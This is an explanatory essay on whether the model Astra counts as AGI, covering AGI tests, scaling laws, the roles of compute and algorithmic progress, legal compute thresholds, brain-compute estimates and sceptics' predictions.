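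Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise total factor productivity, or output for a given amount of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66% over ten years. This is weak evidence about Astra, because the estimate predates the model and companies can take many years to reorganise around a technology that already works.

They also accuse others of weakening the original meaning of AGI, partly by redefining it in economic terms. But Gubrud's original definition was already about replacing people in industrial and military work. Goertzel, who has now tried Astra, told Musser that it only does things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark.

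### Older tests and ten harder tasks

The AGI Society assessed Astra against tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. These include Turing's test, Wozniak's coffee test and the Lovelace test, which a machine passes by creating something that its designers can't explain from its design. For Turing's test and the Lovelace test, the Society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models, and nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the other proposed abilities. The Society also says that no test of AGI is generally accepted.

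It included ten tasks from a bet that Marcus made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they agreed that success at eight of the ten would be strong evidence of generality. They left out physical tasks. Four of the tasks suit ordinary adults, two require an expert and four would stretch the best people in the world. Going by the order of their list, the groups are:

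- Ordinary adults: follow a new film and know when to laugh, understand a new novel, write accurate short biographies and obituaries, and learn almost any new video game within hours.
- Experts: write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, and produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
- The best in the world: write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar, make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, and translate mathematical proofs from any field into a form that a computer can check.

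A system that did every task in the first two groups would have completed only six, so it would also need two from the last group. Hardly any human could pass. One reader commented under the bet that three of these tasks verge on superintelligence, which seems right. An AI that could do the first six would already be a serious candidate for AGI under several current definitions.

After Astra's release, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks (quoted in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*). That may be too harsh. Astra learned ARC Prize's games very quickly, and it helped to formalise the proposed Navier–Stokes proof. But those games are much simpler than most commercial video games, and the agreed test for the mathematics task requires 20 successes out of 20 on papers from different fields. Marcus and Brundage left the decision to a panel of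 judges, who may take months to reach it.

### Who is moving the bar?

People who work in AI have complained for decades that critics redefine intelligence whenever a machine achieves something. Chess, speech recognition and reading printed text all seemed to require intelligence until computers could do them. Forrester, a market research firm, makes a similar complaint about Marcus, who helped write Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI but turned to the ten tasks after Huang's announcement. Forrester considers some of those tasks closer to superintelligence than to AGI.

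Forrester is right that Marcus has supported two quite different standards and cited the harder one. But he and Brundage had published their tasks 20 months before Astra came out, so he did not invent them to exclude it. It's also far from clear that Astra would meet the easier standard. Forrester itself says that Astra loses what it learns when a session ends, so it would probably still do badly on long-term memory storage.

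Raising the bar for AGI can also be reasonable. Once Deep Blue had won without humanlike planning and learning, researchers had good reason to stop treating chess as a sign of those abilities. Dropping chess would have been unfair if Deep Blue had planned and learned as people do. A sceptic who dismisses ARC-AGI-3 should be able to say what Astra lacks and name a task that would reveal it. Kinniment and colleagues' judgment tasks are fairly good examples of such tasks.

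The evidence that companies lower the bar for AGI is at least as good. The billion-dollar company in Huang's test could collapse soon afterwards and still count. Earlier in 2026 Brockman said he was "70 to 80% there", according to R&D World, and described a coming AGI that would still be jagged. Musser thinks the AI field used to redraw the boundary between people and machines with every advance to keep them apart, whereas AI companies are now trying to erase it. Sam Altman has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" but has also said it is "sort of" here. Walsh agreed with the first remark, but told Information Age that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money.

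Forrester says that AGI has arrived, by criteria that it published in August 2025. Nobody can accuse it of adjusting them to suit Astra, but publishing criteria in advance doesn't make them a good standard. Forrester's first stage of AGI requires a system, among other things, to carry out connected tasks over several days, notice gaps in its own knowledge, refine its actions using memory and self-criticism, and combine tools into more complex ones. But the system has to be effective only in a specific domain and under close supervision. A system confined to one domain isn't general in the sense that Pennachin and Goertzel had in mind, and one that needs close supervision isn't "highly autonomous", as OpenAI's Charter requires.

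Marcus's standard for AGI is very high and Forrester's is much lower, but both are written down, so other people can check Astra against them and argue about whether they are too strict or too lenient. In September, Brockman and Huang gave no standard that others could check. Brockman could have used OpenAI's written definition, which dates from 2018, and claimed that Astra outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. He would then have had to produce evidence about most kinds of work, which neither a set of unfamiliar games nor a set of mathematics problems can provide.

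## How does more computing power make AI models more capable?

When Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived, he mentioned the 100,000 Nvidia chips behind Astra. The number of chips can't establish what a model can do, but there is very good evidence that chips help cause progress. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers trained hundreds of models in much the same way but varied the amount of computing power.

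### Scaling laws

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, it gives every possible next token a probability. Developers measure the error in these predictions with a number called the loss. They take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, then average the results over a large amount of text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 10% would have a loss of 2.3, and one that always gave it 50%, a loss of 0.69. Training adjusts the model's stored numbers, or parameters, to lower the loss.

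Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. Most were Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. The loss followed a simple formula, known as a scaling law:

loss ∝ (training compute)^(−0.050)

Each tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by about 11%, since 10^(−0.050) is about 0.89. The pattern held while compute grew about a hundred-million-fold. Details such as the number of layers in a model made little difference. Kaplan and colleagues added that the loss must eventually level off before reaching zero.

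A developer could now cheaply train some small models and predict the loss of a large one before paying for it. But the developer also had to divide any extra compute between a larger model and more training text. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of it for a larger model. With ten times the compute, they advised making the model 5.5 times larger and training it on 1.8 times as much text. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this advice led to very large models such as OpenAI's GPT-3.

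Kaplan and colleagues' advice turned out to be wrong. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. They thought the earlier error came partly from using mostly small models. The training timetable was another reason. Developers normally make smaller adjustments to a model as training nears its end, but Kaplan and colleagues had used the same timetable for every run, which made short runs look worse than necessary.

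Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusion on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. They used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, a model with a quarter of the parameters, on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests and beat Gopher by more than seven percentage points on a large set of exam questions. More compute makes models better, but a developer can waste a lot of it by training too large a model on too little text.

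Their scaling law separates the effects of size and text:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

- L is the loss.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is a floor that no model can get below, because even a perfect reader can't always guess the next word.
- A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from the results.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants fitted the data badly. The margins of error were also so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed that their software had stopped before finding the best fit. The corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

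Training a model takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. With ten times as much compute, parameters (N) and tokens (D) could both grow by a factor of √10, or about 3.16.

| Training compute | Parameters | Tokens | Loss due to limited size | Loss due to limited text | Total loss |
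| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 × 10²³ FLOP | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.055 | 0.049 | 1.921 |
| 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |

The first tenfold increase lowers the total loss by only 2.7%, but removes a third of the part above the floor. The next removes a third of what remains above the floor, which is a smaller amount. The typical probability the model assigns to the right token (the geometric mean) rises from 13.9% to 14.6% and then to 15.2%, and could never exceed 16.2%.

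A developer's chips determine how quickly it can train a model. If a training run takes three months, a run with ten times as many operations would take two and a half years on the same chips. By then competitors would probably have released several new models, so a developer that wants the lower loss soon has to get more chips.

### From lower loss to new abilities

People buy AI models for what they can do, not for a small improvement in prediction, such as giving the next token a probability of 14.6% instead of 13.9%. A model can gain a useful ability with little change in its loss, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text, most of which has nothing to do with any particular skill. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a difficult sum, and a model learns to get these tokens right, so that its loss on them falls from 5 to 0. Its average loss falls by just 0.0005.

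Small improvements at each step can also add up to a sudden change in how often a model finishes a long task. If a task has 100 steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes the whole task in 0.6% of attempts. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes the task in 37% of attempts.

Test scores show a similar pattern. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) compares models on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Most models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP did about as well as guessing, and some did worse because they handled the format incorrectly. Above that level, scores rose by around 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. A developer who had seen only the smaller models' results might have concluded that compute didn't help.

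Next-token training is only the first stage, called pre-training. In post-training, developers teach the model to follow instructions, solve problems and refuse some requests. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) finds that, before post-training, models with more pre-training sometimes score below models with less. But the best scores after post-training rise steadily with compute. More compute seems to raise the level of capability a model can reach, but developers still need post-training to reach it.

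### How much of the progress came from compute?

Developers in the real world change everything at once, so it is harder to tell how much of their progress came from compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the causes statistically. They collected data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and used scores on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. Their regression was:

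ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + remainder

- y is the model's score, corrected for guessing. The left side is the score's log-odds, which can keep rising as the score approaches 100%.
- C is the training compute, so a tenfold increase adds 0.79.
- The period term captures methods that spread through the whole field.
- The developer term captures a company's lasting advantages, such as better data or engineers.
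- The remainder is whatever is peculiar to one model.

An increase of 0.79 in log-odds raises a score from 20% to 35%, from 50% to 69%, or from 85% to 93%.

Any other advantage can be measured by the extra compute needed to match it. With the same developer and compute, a model from the last period (July 2024 to March 2025) scored 0.69 higher in log-odds than one from the first (October 2022 to September 2023). To match this estimated gain from shared methods, a developer in the first period would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute (10^(0.69 ÷ 0.79)). All of the gain appeared by the middle period, so either shared progress stalled in 2024 or the estimate is too noisy to show when the gain occurred.

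Developers also differed greatly in how much capability they got from their compute. Mertens and colleagues estimate that a typical small developer would have needed 60 times as much compute to match Microsoft's results. But some of Microsoft's advantage may come from OpenAI's compute. As Epoch AI points out, Microsoft's phi-4 was trained partly on text written by OpenAI's stronger GPT-4o, and the regression leaves GPT-4o's training compute out of phi-4's total.

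After allowing for developer and date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used their compute 41 times as effectively as models at the 10th. Some of these models were specialised for other kinds of task, and some were experiments. Errors in the compute estimates would also affect this figure.

#### Why 32% and 80–90% can both be right

Across all 809 models, compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores. About 47% was specific to individual models, and the rest came from developers and shared methods. The figure for compute is low partly because 770 of the models came from a public leaderboard, where many people had adapted the same 211 base models. Two adaptations of the same base usually have the same compute in the data, so compute can't explain why one scores higher.

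Mertens and colleagues compared the best model from the first period in their data, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best from the last period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%.

| Source of the change | Log-odds |
| --- | --- |
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Shared methods | +0.7 |
| The developer's own methods | +0.3 |
| Factors peculiar to the model | −1.3 |
| Total (the parts differ slightly because of rounding) | +2.5 |

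Mertens and colleagues estimate that GPT-4.5 used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, which adds 2.9 in log-odds. A 41-fold advantage in efficiency would add only 1.3. Compute therefore matters much more than efficiency in this comparison, though it often doesn't explain why one ordinary model beats another. The researchers attribute 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute, and summarise this as 80–90%.

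That range is probably too high. The comparison starts well below the frontier, because OpenAI had released GPT-4 four months before Llama 2, and GPT-4 used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, over 12 times as much as Llama 2 70B. The figure for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, is an outsider's estimate. At 40% of their peak 8-bit speed, 100,000 H100s would have needed about 19 months to do that much computation. If the true figure was a tenth as large, compute contributed 2.1 instead of 2.9.

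Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without such estimates, using DeepSeek V3 as the later model, and again found that compute mattered most. But they appear to have counted all 671 billion of DeepSeek V3's parameters, although the model uses only about 37 billion for each token. Counting only those lowers its training compute from about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to 3 × 10²⁴, and compute's contribution from 1.5 to roughly 0.5. (The published parts of that comparison don't add up to the published total either.)

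A tenfold increase in compute also added less to the log-odds among the larger half of the major developers' models, 0.47 instead of 0.79. At that rate, a 5,000-fold increase would account for about 1.7 of the 2.5 difference in log-odds between GPT-4.5 and Llama 2 70B. Compute would still be the biggest single factor, but by a smaller margin.

The data also end in March 2025 and come mainly from one benchmark, although a second analysis with difficult mathematics problems gave similar results. Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because they didn't know how much compute the models used while answering. When they put those models back in, compute remained the largest factor at the frontier but mattered less. Reasoning models have since become much more important.

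### A better model from less training

OpenAI used to increase training compute about a hundredfold from one numbered GPT model to the next, but it did not do so for GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5's final training run very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5's, yet GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding.

The explanation is post-training, which until 2024 typically used about a hundredth as much compute as pre-training. Developers then learned to get much more from it with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, such as a math problem, many times, and a program or another model scores the attempts. Training then makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. This takes compute because the model has to write out every attempt, including the failures.

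Further training after pre-training can produce very large gains. DeepSeek's R1-Zero scored 10% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, before reinforcement learning and 71% after it. According to Epoch AI, the reinforcement learning took about a fifth as much compute as the model's pre-training. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, while GPT-4o, probably its base model, scored 48%. The extra training likely took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training.

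As a rough illustration, Epoch AI supposes that GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, OpenAI could have matched its performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. OpenAI could also have applied these methods to GPT-4.5 itself, but that would have required more time, more experiments and more problems to train on. OpenAI faced strong competition, and Anthropic's models had been consistently better at coding.

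Mertens and colleagues' frontier result is therefore a poor guide to what happened next, because it covers a period when developers improved their best models largely through pre-training. But GPT-5 doesn't show that chips had stopped mattering, since a firm needs chips to discover training methods that use less compute as well as to apply them. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

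Post-training can't remain a small share of training compute if it keeps growing. If it starts at 1%, a tenfold increase raises the total by only 9%, but two more tenfold increases would bring the total to about 11 times the original. Epoch AI expected this growth to push training compute up again, and predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more than GPT-4.5. Huang's figure of 100,000 chips isn't enough to determine whether Astra used more than GPT-4.5, because the number of operations also depends on how fast the chips were and how long they ran.

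Reasoning models also use more compute after training. To answer a question, a model performs about 2 operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 billion operations per token. If it writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning instead of a 500-token answer, it uses a hundred times as much compute. The extra tokens let it try several approaches and check its work. For example, with the same training, Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness at maximum reasoning effort than at low effort.

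A single score for a model is misleading because its performance can change with the amount of computing power used to run it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting performance at many levels of inference compute. If extra compute doesn't help, the model may have reached its limit, or the tester may have set it up to use the compute poorly. A firm can use additional chips to run the same model for longer on each problem, serve more users or train its next model, but it has to choose among these uses.

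### Algorithmic progress

Researchers use "algorithmic progress" to mean improvements that lower the compute needed for a given level of performance. They usually include better training data as well as better algorithms. If methods become four times as efficient and a firm also uses five times as much compute, the firm's "effective compute" rises 20-fold.

Researchers estimate the rate in several ways. *The Price of Progress* (2025) measures how quickly the cost of running open models has fallen, excluding the part due to cheaper hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models with Meta's Llama families. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the fall in the least compute that anyone has needed to reach a given score. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho gives a personal best guess based on a review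 of many such estimates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

| Source | Yearly gain in efficiency |
| --- | --- |
| *The Price of Progress* | About 3× |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared methods only | About 3.5× (7.5× spread over some 20 months) |
| Amodei | About 4× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 4× to 8×, depending on the comparison |
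| Ho, for Epoch AI | About 10×, with an 80% chance of 2× to 50× |
| MIRI | 16× to 60× |

Over three years, a gain of 3× a year compounds to 27×, while 16× a year compounds to about 4,000×. Some of the spread between estimates is real, because it is usually easier to reproduce an existing ability with less compute than to produce a new one. The MIRI estimate measures this kind of reproduction. Mertens and colleagues found something similar at the bottom of their scale, where the compute that major developers needed for a score of 15% fell 50-fold in about two years.

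Weak data account for much of the rest. Firms rarely publish their training compute, and few models reach any given score, so one unusual pair of models can greatly distort an estimate of efficiency gains. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. At that pace, efficiency would improve about 240 million times in a year, which is implausible. Epoch AI also warns that developers may train their models to do well on particular benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is.

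The share of AI progress credited to compute depends on estimates like these. In *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, Eli assumes that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and puts algorithmic progress at 6.3-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, where equal multiples count equally, compute accounts for 45% of the progress. If algorithmic progress were 3-fold a year, the share would be 58%, and at 10-fold it would be 40%. A share of roughly half seems more believable than 80–90%, at least for recent years.

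#### Methods that work only at scale

It may be a mistake to try to separate the contributions of computing power and better algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) experimentally compares modern Transformers with LSTMs, an older design that processes text one token at a time. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI's account.

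Extending these trends to the size of modern training runs gives a total efficiency gain of about 3,360-fold over roughly a decade. Most of it came from the switch to Transformers and from Chinchilla's better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Innovations that help equally at every scale contributed only 2.6-fold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) spreads that 2.6-fold gain over 2012 to 2023, or about 9% a year. For training runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain over the decade might have been only 20-fold.

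On this account, a laboratory with few chips could adopt every new method and still miss most of the benefit. This is a strong argument that chips cause progress, because they would be responsible for part of the progress that seems to come from clever methods. However, the supporting experiments were very small, using at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the results for modern models depend on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude.

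Ho thinks better data must also explain much of the progress, since models improved in 2025 without much growth in training compute. One technique is distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities and took only 3% as much compute to train. But someone had to train the larger model first, so this kind of efficiency still depends on someone having many chips.

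### Compute thresholds in law

Some laws use training compute as a stand-in for capability. Under the European Union's AI Act, officials presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce serious risks, though it can argue that its model doesn't pose them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

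When the EU drafted its law, compute was a reasonable proxy. Pre-training took 90–99% of all training compute, and more of it fairly reliably produced a more capable model. Epoch AI, in an article with writers from Google DeepMind, makes three objections to relying on it now:

- A FLOP of reasoning training can add far more capability than a FLOP of pre-training, so a model below the threshold could be more capable than one above it.
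- The count can miss compute outside the main training run. With distillation, it usually leaves out the training of the larger model. The EU includes the compute used to generate artificial training data, while President Biden's executive order, which the government has since revoked, did not.
- Tools and longer reasoning can make a model much more capable after its training has ended.

Ordinary algorithmic progress is less of a problem because governments can lower a threshold as methods improve, though they would have to do so often. If efficiency rises tenfold a year, a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take only 10²⁵ FLOP next year.

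Many developers also don't disclose enough for outsiders to calculate their training compute. To find models above 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI searched for those that scored at least as well as the weakest models known to have used that much. Outsiders therefore have to estimate compute from capability, which is the reverse of how the laws are used.

Epoch AI favors keeping compute thresholds. Developers know roughly how much compute a training run will use before it begins, auditors can check the figure afterwards, and the most capable models will probably still come from some of the largest runs. A government can therefore use a threshold to choose which models to examine, as long as it also tests what they can do. The number of models to examine is growing quickly. The first model above 10²⁶ FLOP in Epoch AI's data was Grok-3, in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the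 start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

Both thresholds apply to the computation used to train a model, not to the chips a firm owns. Meta could have used its 600,000 H100-equivalents to run Reels for years without training a model that California's law covers.

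## Could more computing power alone produce AGI?

Extra computing power makes AI models better, but it might never make them good enough to count as AGI. In theory, an unlimited amount would be enough under at least one definition. Marcus Hutter, who devised the ideal agent AIXI, also described a cut-down version that a computer could run. It considers every program up to a chosen length and follows the one with the best provable reward. However, the number of programs doubles with each extra bit. There are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ programs of 300 bits, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and 300 bits can store only about 38 letters of text.

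People disagree about whether the computing power that firms can afford would be enough to produce AGI with today's methods and modest improvements to them. Sarma and colleagues call this arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting. Those who think so tend to expect AGI by the early 2030s, while those who think AI needs a fundamentally new method give dates from the 2030s to well after 2050.

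### The bitter lesson

In the 1970s, AI researchers asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules. The program contained only the expertise that the doctors could put into words. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* contrasts this approach with today's language models, which learn from huge amounts of text.

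In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wrote that researchers like to build their own understanding of a problem into a program. He argued that this helps at first, but that a general method using much more computation later overtakes it. His examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He thought search and learning were the two general methods that could keep improving as computing power grew.

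Language models have also done well on tests that looked hard when they came out. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 44% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. By 2024, several models scored over 86%, close to the roughly 90% that human experts get. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set, Sarma and colleagues list early results of about 8% and later ones of up to 37%. People who expect scaling to produce AGI see no principled reason for it to stop working at any particular size. Transformer agrees that there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon.

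Sutton argues that general methods beat handcrafted ones, not that the current general method is good enough. Transformers replaced LSTMs even though both learn from data. Sutton also doubts that language models are the right method. R&D World quotes him praising Gary Marcus for making the case against them "again and again". It describes this as a reversal, but it need not be one, because language models start by imitating what people have written, and Sutton would rather have systems learn from their own experience.

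### Do chips already match the brain?

The human brain is a physical object that produces general intelligence, so some finite amount of computation may be enough to do the same. Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate that amount in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). One of his methods counts signals between nerve cells. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections that carry these signals, and each carries an average of 0.1 to 1 signals per second. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 FLOP to imitate the effect of each signal, which gives a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

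After considering other methods, he thought that 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough, and that there was less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10²¹. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second at its peak, so how Meta's 600,000 H100-equivalents compare with brains depends heavily on where in that range the true figure lies.

| FLOP per second for one brain | H100s needed to match it | Brains matched by Meta's total |
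| --- | --- | --- |
| 10¹³ | 0.005 | 120 million |
| 10¹⁵ | 0.5 | 1.2 million |
| 10¹⁷ | 50 | 12,000 |
| 10²¹ | 500,000 | 1.2 |

If Carlsmith's central estimate is right, a single H100 is more than enough hardware for a human-level mind. Nobody has made one H100 do everything a person can do, so either the estimate is too low or something other than hardware is missing. Carlsmith warned that his figures assumed the right software, which might be very hard to create.

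In *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020), his colleague Ajeya Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train such a system, and compared several reference points. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for about 30 years, or a billion seconds, performs 10²⁴ FLOP. At the other extreme, she estimated that all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history performed about 10⁴¹ FLOP. GPT-4's training used more than ten times the lower figure, but did not produce AGI. All the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, running at full speed, would take about 80 billion years to reach the higher figure.

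Cotra gave the most weight to estimates between these two. Her median date for "transformative AI", which would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, partly because she adopted a less demanding threshold for transformative AI and partly because she now thought that training that needs less computing power might be enough.

Sarma and colleagues note that modest changes to the biological assumptions can move the forecast by decades. They add that nobody has demonstrated the assumed link between matching the brain's computation and reaching AGI. The estimates are useful against the claim that computers are hopelessly less powerful than brains, but they can't show that more chips would be enough to produce AGI.

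### What sceptics think is missing

Yann LeCun has been one of the most prominent critics of scaling large language models (LLMs). "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs," he said before leaving Meta in 2025. He thinks these models lack contact with the physical world, the ability to plan, and a world model, which predicts what will happen if a system takes a particular action. A robot carrying a full cup of coffee, for example, could use a world model to choose a walking speed that wouldn't spill it.

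LeCun proposes training systems to predict an abstract description of what comes next instead of every detail. Such a system could predict that a tree will still be there after the wind blows through it, without trying to predict how each leaf will move, which is impossible. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a good world model could let a system plan for a task it had never practised. This research programme is reasonable, but it doesn't prove that language models lack a world model. Agüera y Arcas's argument about next-word prediction suggests that they have learned at least part of one.

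Marcus objects to treating scaling laws as laws of nature. He compares them to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, and says that trend eventually ended. He is right that a formula fitted to past models can't guarantee anything about future ones. Kaplan and colleagues' advice on model size proved wrong within two years, even though their data had followed a smooth curve. Scaling laws also predict average error on text, so a law could hold even if some important ability never appeared.

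His recent evidence is weaker. According to R&D World, he said that Meta's Llama 4 "fell off the curve" and that GPT-5 was "just okay". Llama 4 may only show that Meta made mistakes. GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, so it can't show what happens when a developer uses much more compute.

Joscha Bach complains that current systems are wasteful. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be much more compact than a person and wouldn't need vast computing power to answer the simplest query. Current systems also train on far more text than people read. Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens come to about a trillion words, which would take a person reading eight hours a day about 24,000 years. People have other advantages, including inherited brain structure and years of sight, sound and touch, but they learn a great deal from much less text. This is a good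 reason to think that better methods exist, but not that the wasteful method must fail.

A shortage of training text may become a more serious problem. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will have used up the stock of high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, extra chips wouldn't fully make up for the shortage. The formula predicts a loss of 1.886 for a model with 700 billion parameters trained on 14 trillion tokens. With the same amount of text, even an infinitely large model could only reach about 1.850. A developer with enough text could get the same improvement from roughly a hundredfold increase in compute. Developers can generate artificial text and practice problems, but nobody knows how far these can replace human writing.

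### What AI researchers thought in 2025

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed its community and found that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI (AAAI, 2025). Fortune presented this as evidence that most academics in the field agree with LeCun.

The survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on robots and other AI with a physical body. If the questions on AGI attracted a similar share, the 76% figure is based on the answers of roughly 150 to 260 people, who may have had stronger opinions than the rest.

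The phrase "current AI approaches" covers more than language models, so the respondents were not simply agreeing with LeCun. Its meaning also changes as the field does. When AAAI published the results in March 2025, developers had only recently begun to use reinforcement learning on a large scale to train reasoning models. Someone answering in late 2026 would probably count that as a current approach, while someone answering in 2024 might have considered it new.

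No later survey seems to have asked the same question. Constantin (2026) reports in *Stanford AI100 report* that Stanford's hundred-year study of AI similarly concluded in November 2026 that scaling was hitting limits. That is one study group's opinion and does not show whether the 76% has risen or fallen.

### Which predictions have held up?

Some of the sceptics' claims were specific enough to check. On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, LeCun said that if someone pushes a table, an object on it moves too, and that no text explains this. He concluded that no language model would ever learn it, however powerful. By 2023, chatbots could correctly answer questions about situations like this.

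In slides for a 2023 talk, LeCun made a more mathematical argument. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking an answer irretrievably off course. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then:

P = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is one in a thousand, a 1,000-token answer would be right 37% of the time, and a 50,000-token answer would almost never be right. Reasoning models now write answers that long and often get them right. The formula assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake, but reinforcement learning has made models much better at noticing their mistakes and trying again. LeCun had said that only a major redesign would fix the problem, but reasoning models still write one token at a time, so the change was smaller than he seems to have had in mind.

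Many of AAAI's respondents probably underestimated neural networks as well. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 62% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning they work with explicit facts and rules, as the medical program did. Frontier models can use symbolic tools such as calculators and proof checkers, but the models themselves are neural networks. Such tools are unlikely to account for half of what Astra can do in mathematics.

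Even recent findings have dated quickly. In March 2026, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reported that frontier models scored much lower on the second and third ARC-AGI tests than on the first. Six months later, Astra got a near-perfect score on the third test using OpenAI's memory features.

The objection about continual learning has held up much better. According to The Decoder, the AAAI panel said that AI systems couldn't learn continuously, struggled with long-term planning and lacked the structured memory of events that people have. AI models have become better at long tasks, but not at lasting learning. Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works* describes Ben Goertzel's "robot college student test", which a machine would pass by going through college as a student does. Astra would presumably still fail, because it loses what it learns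 when a session ends.

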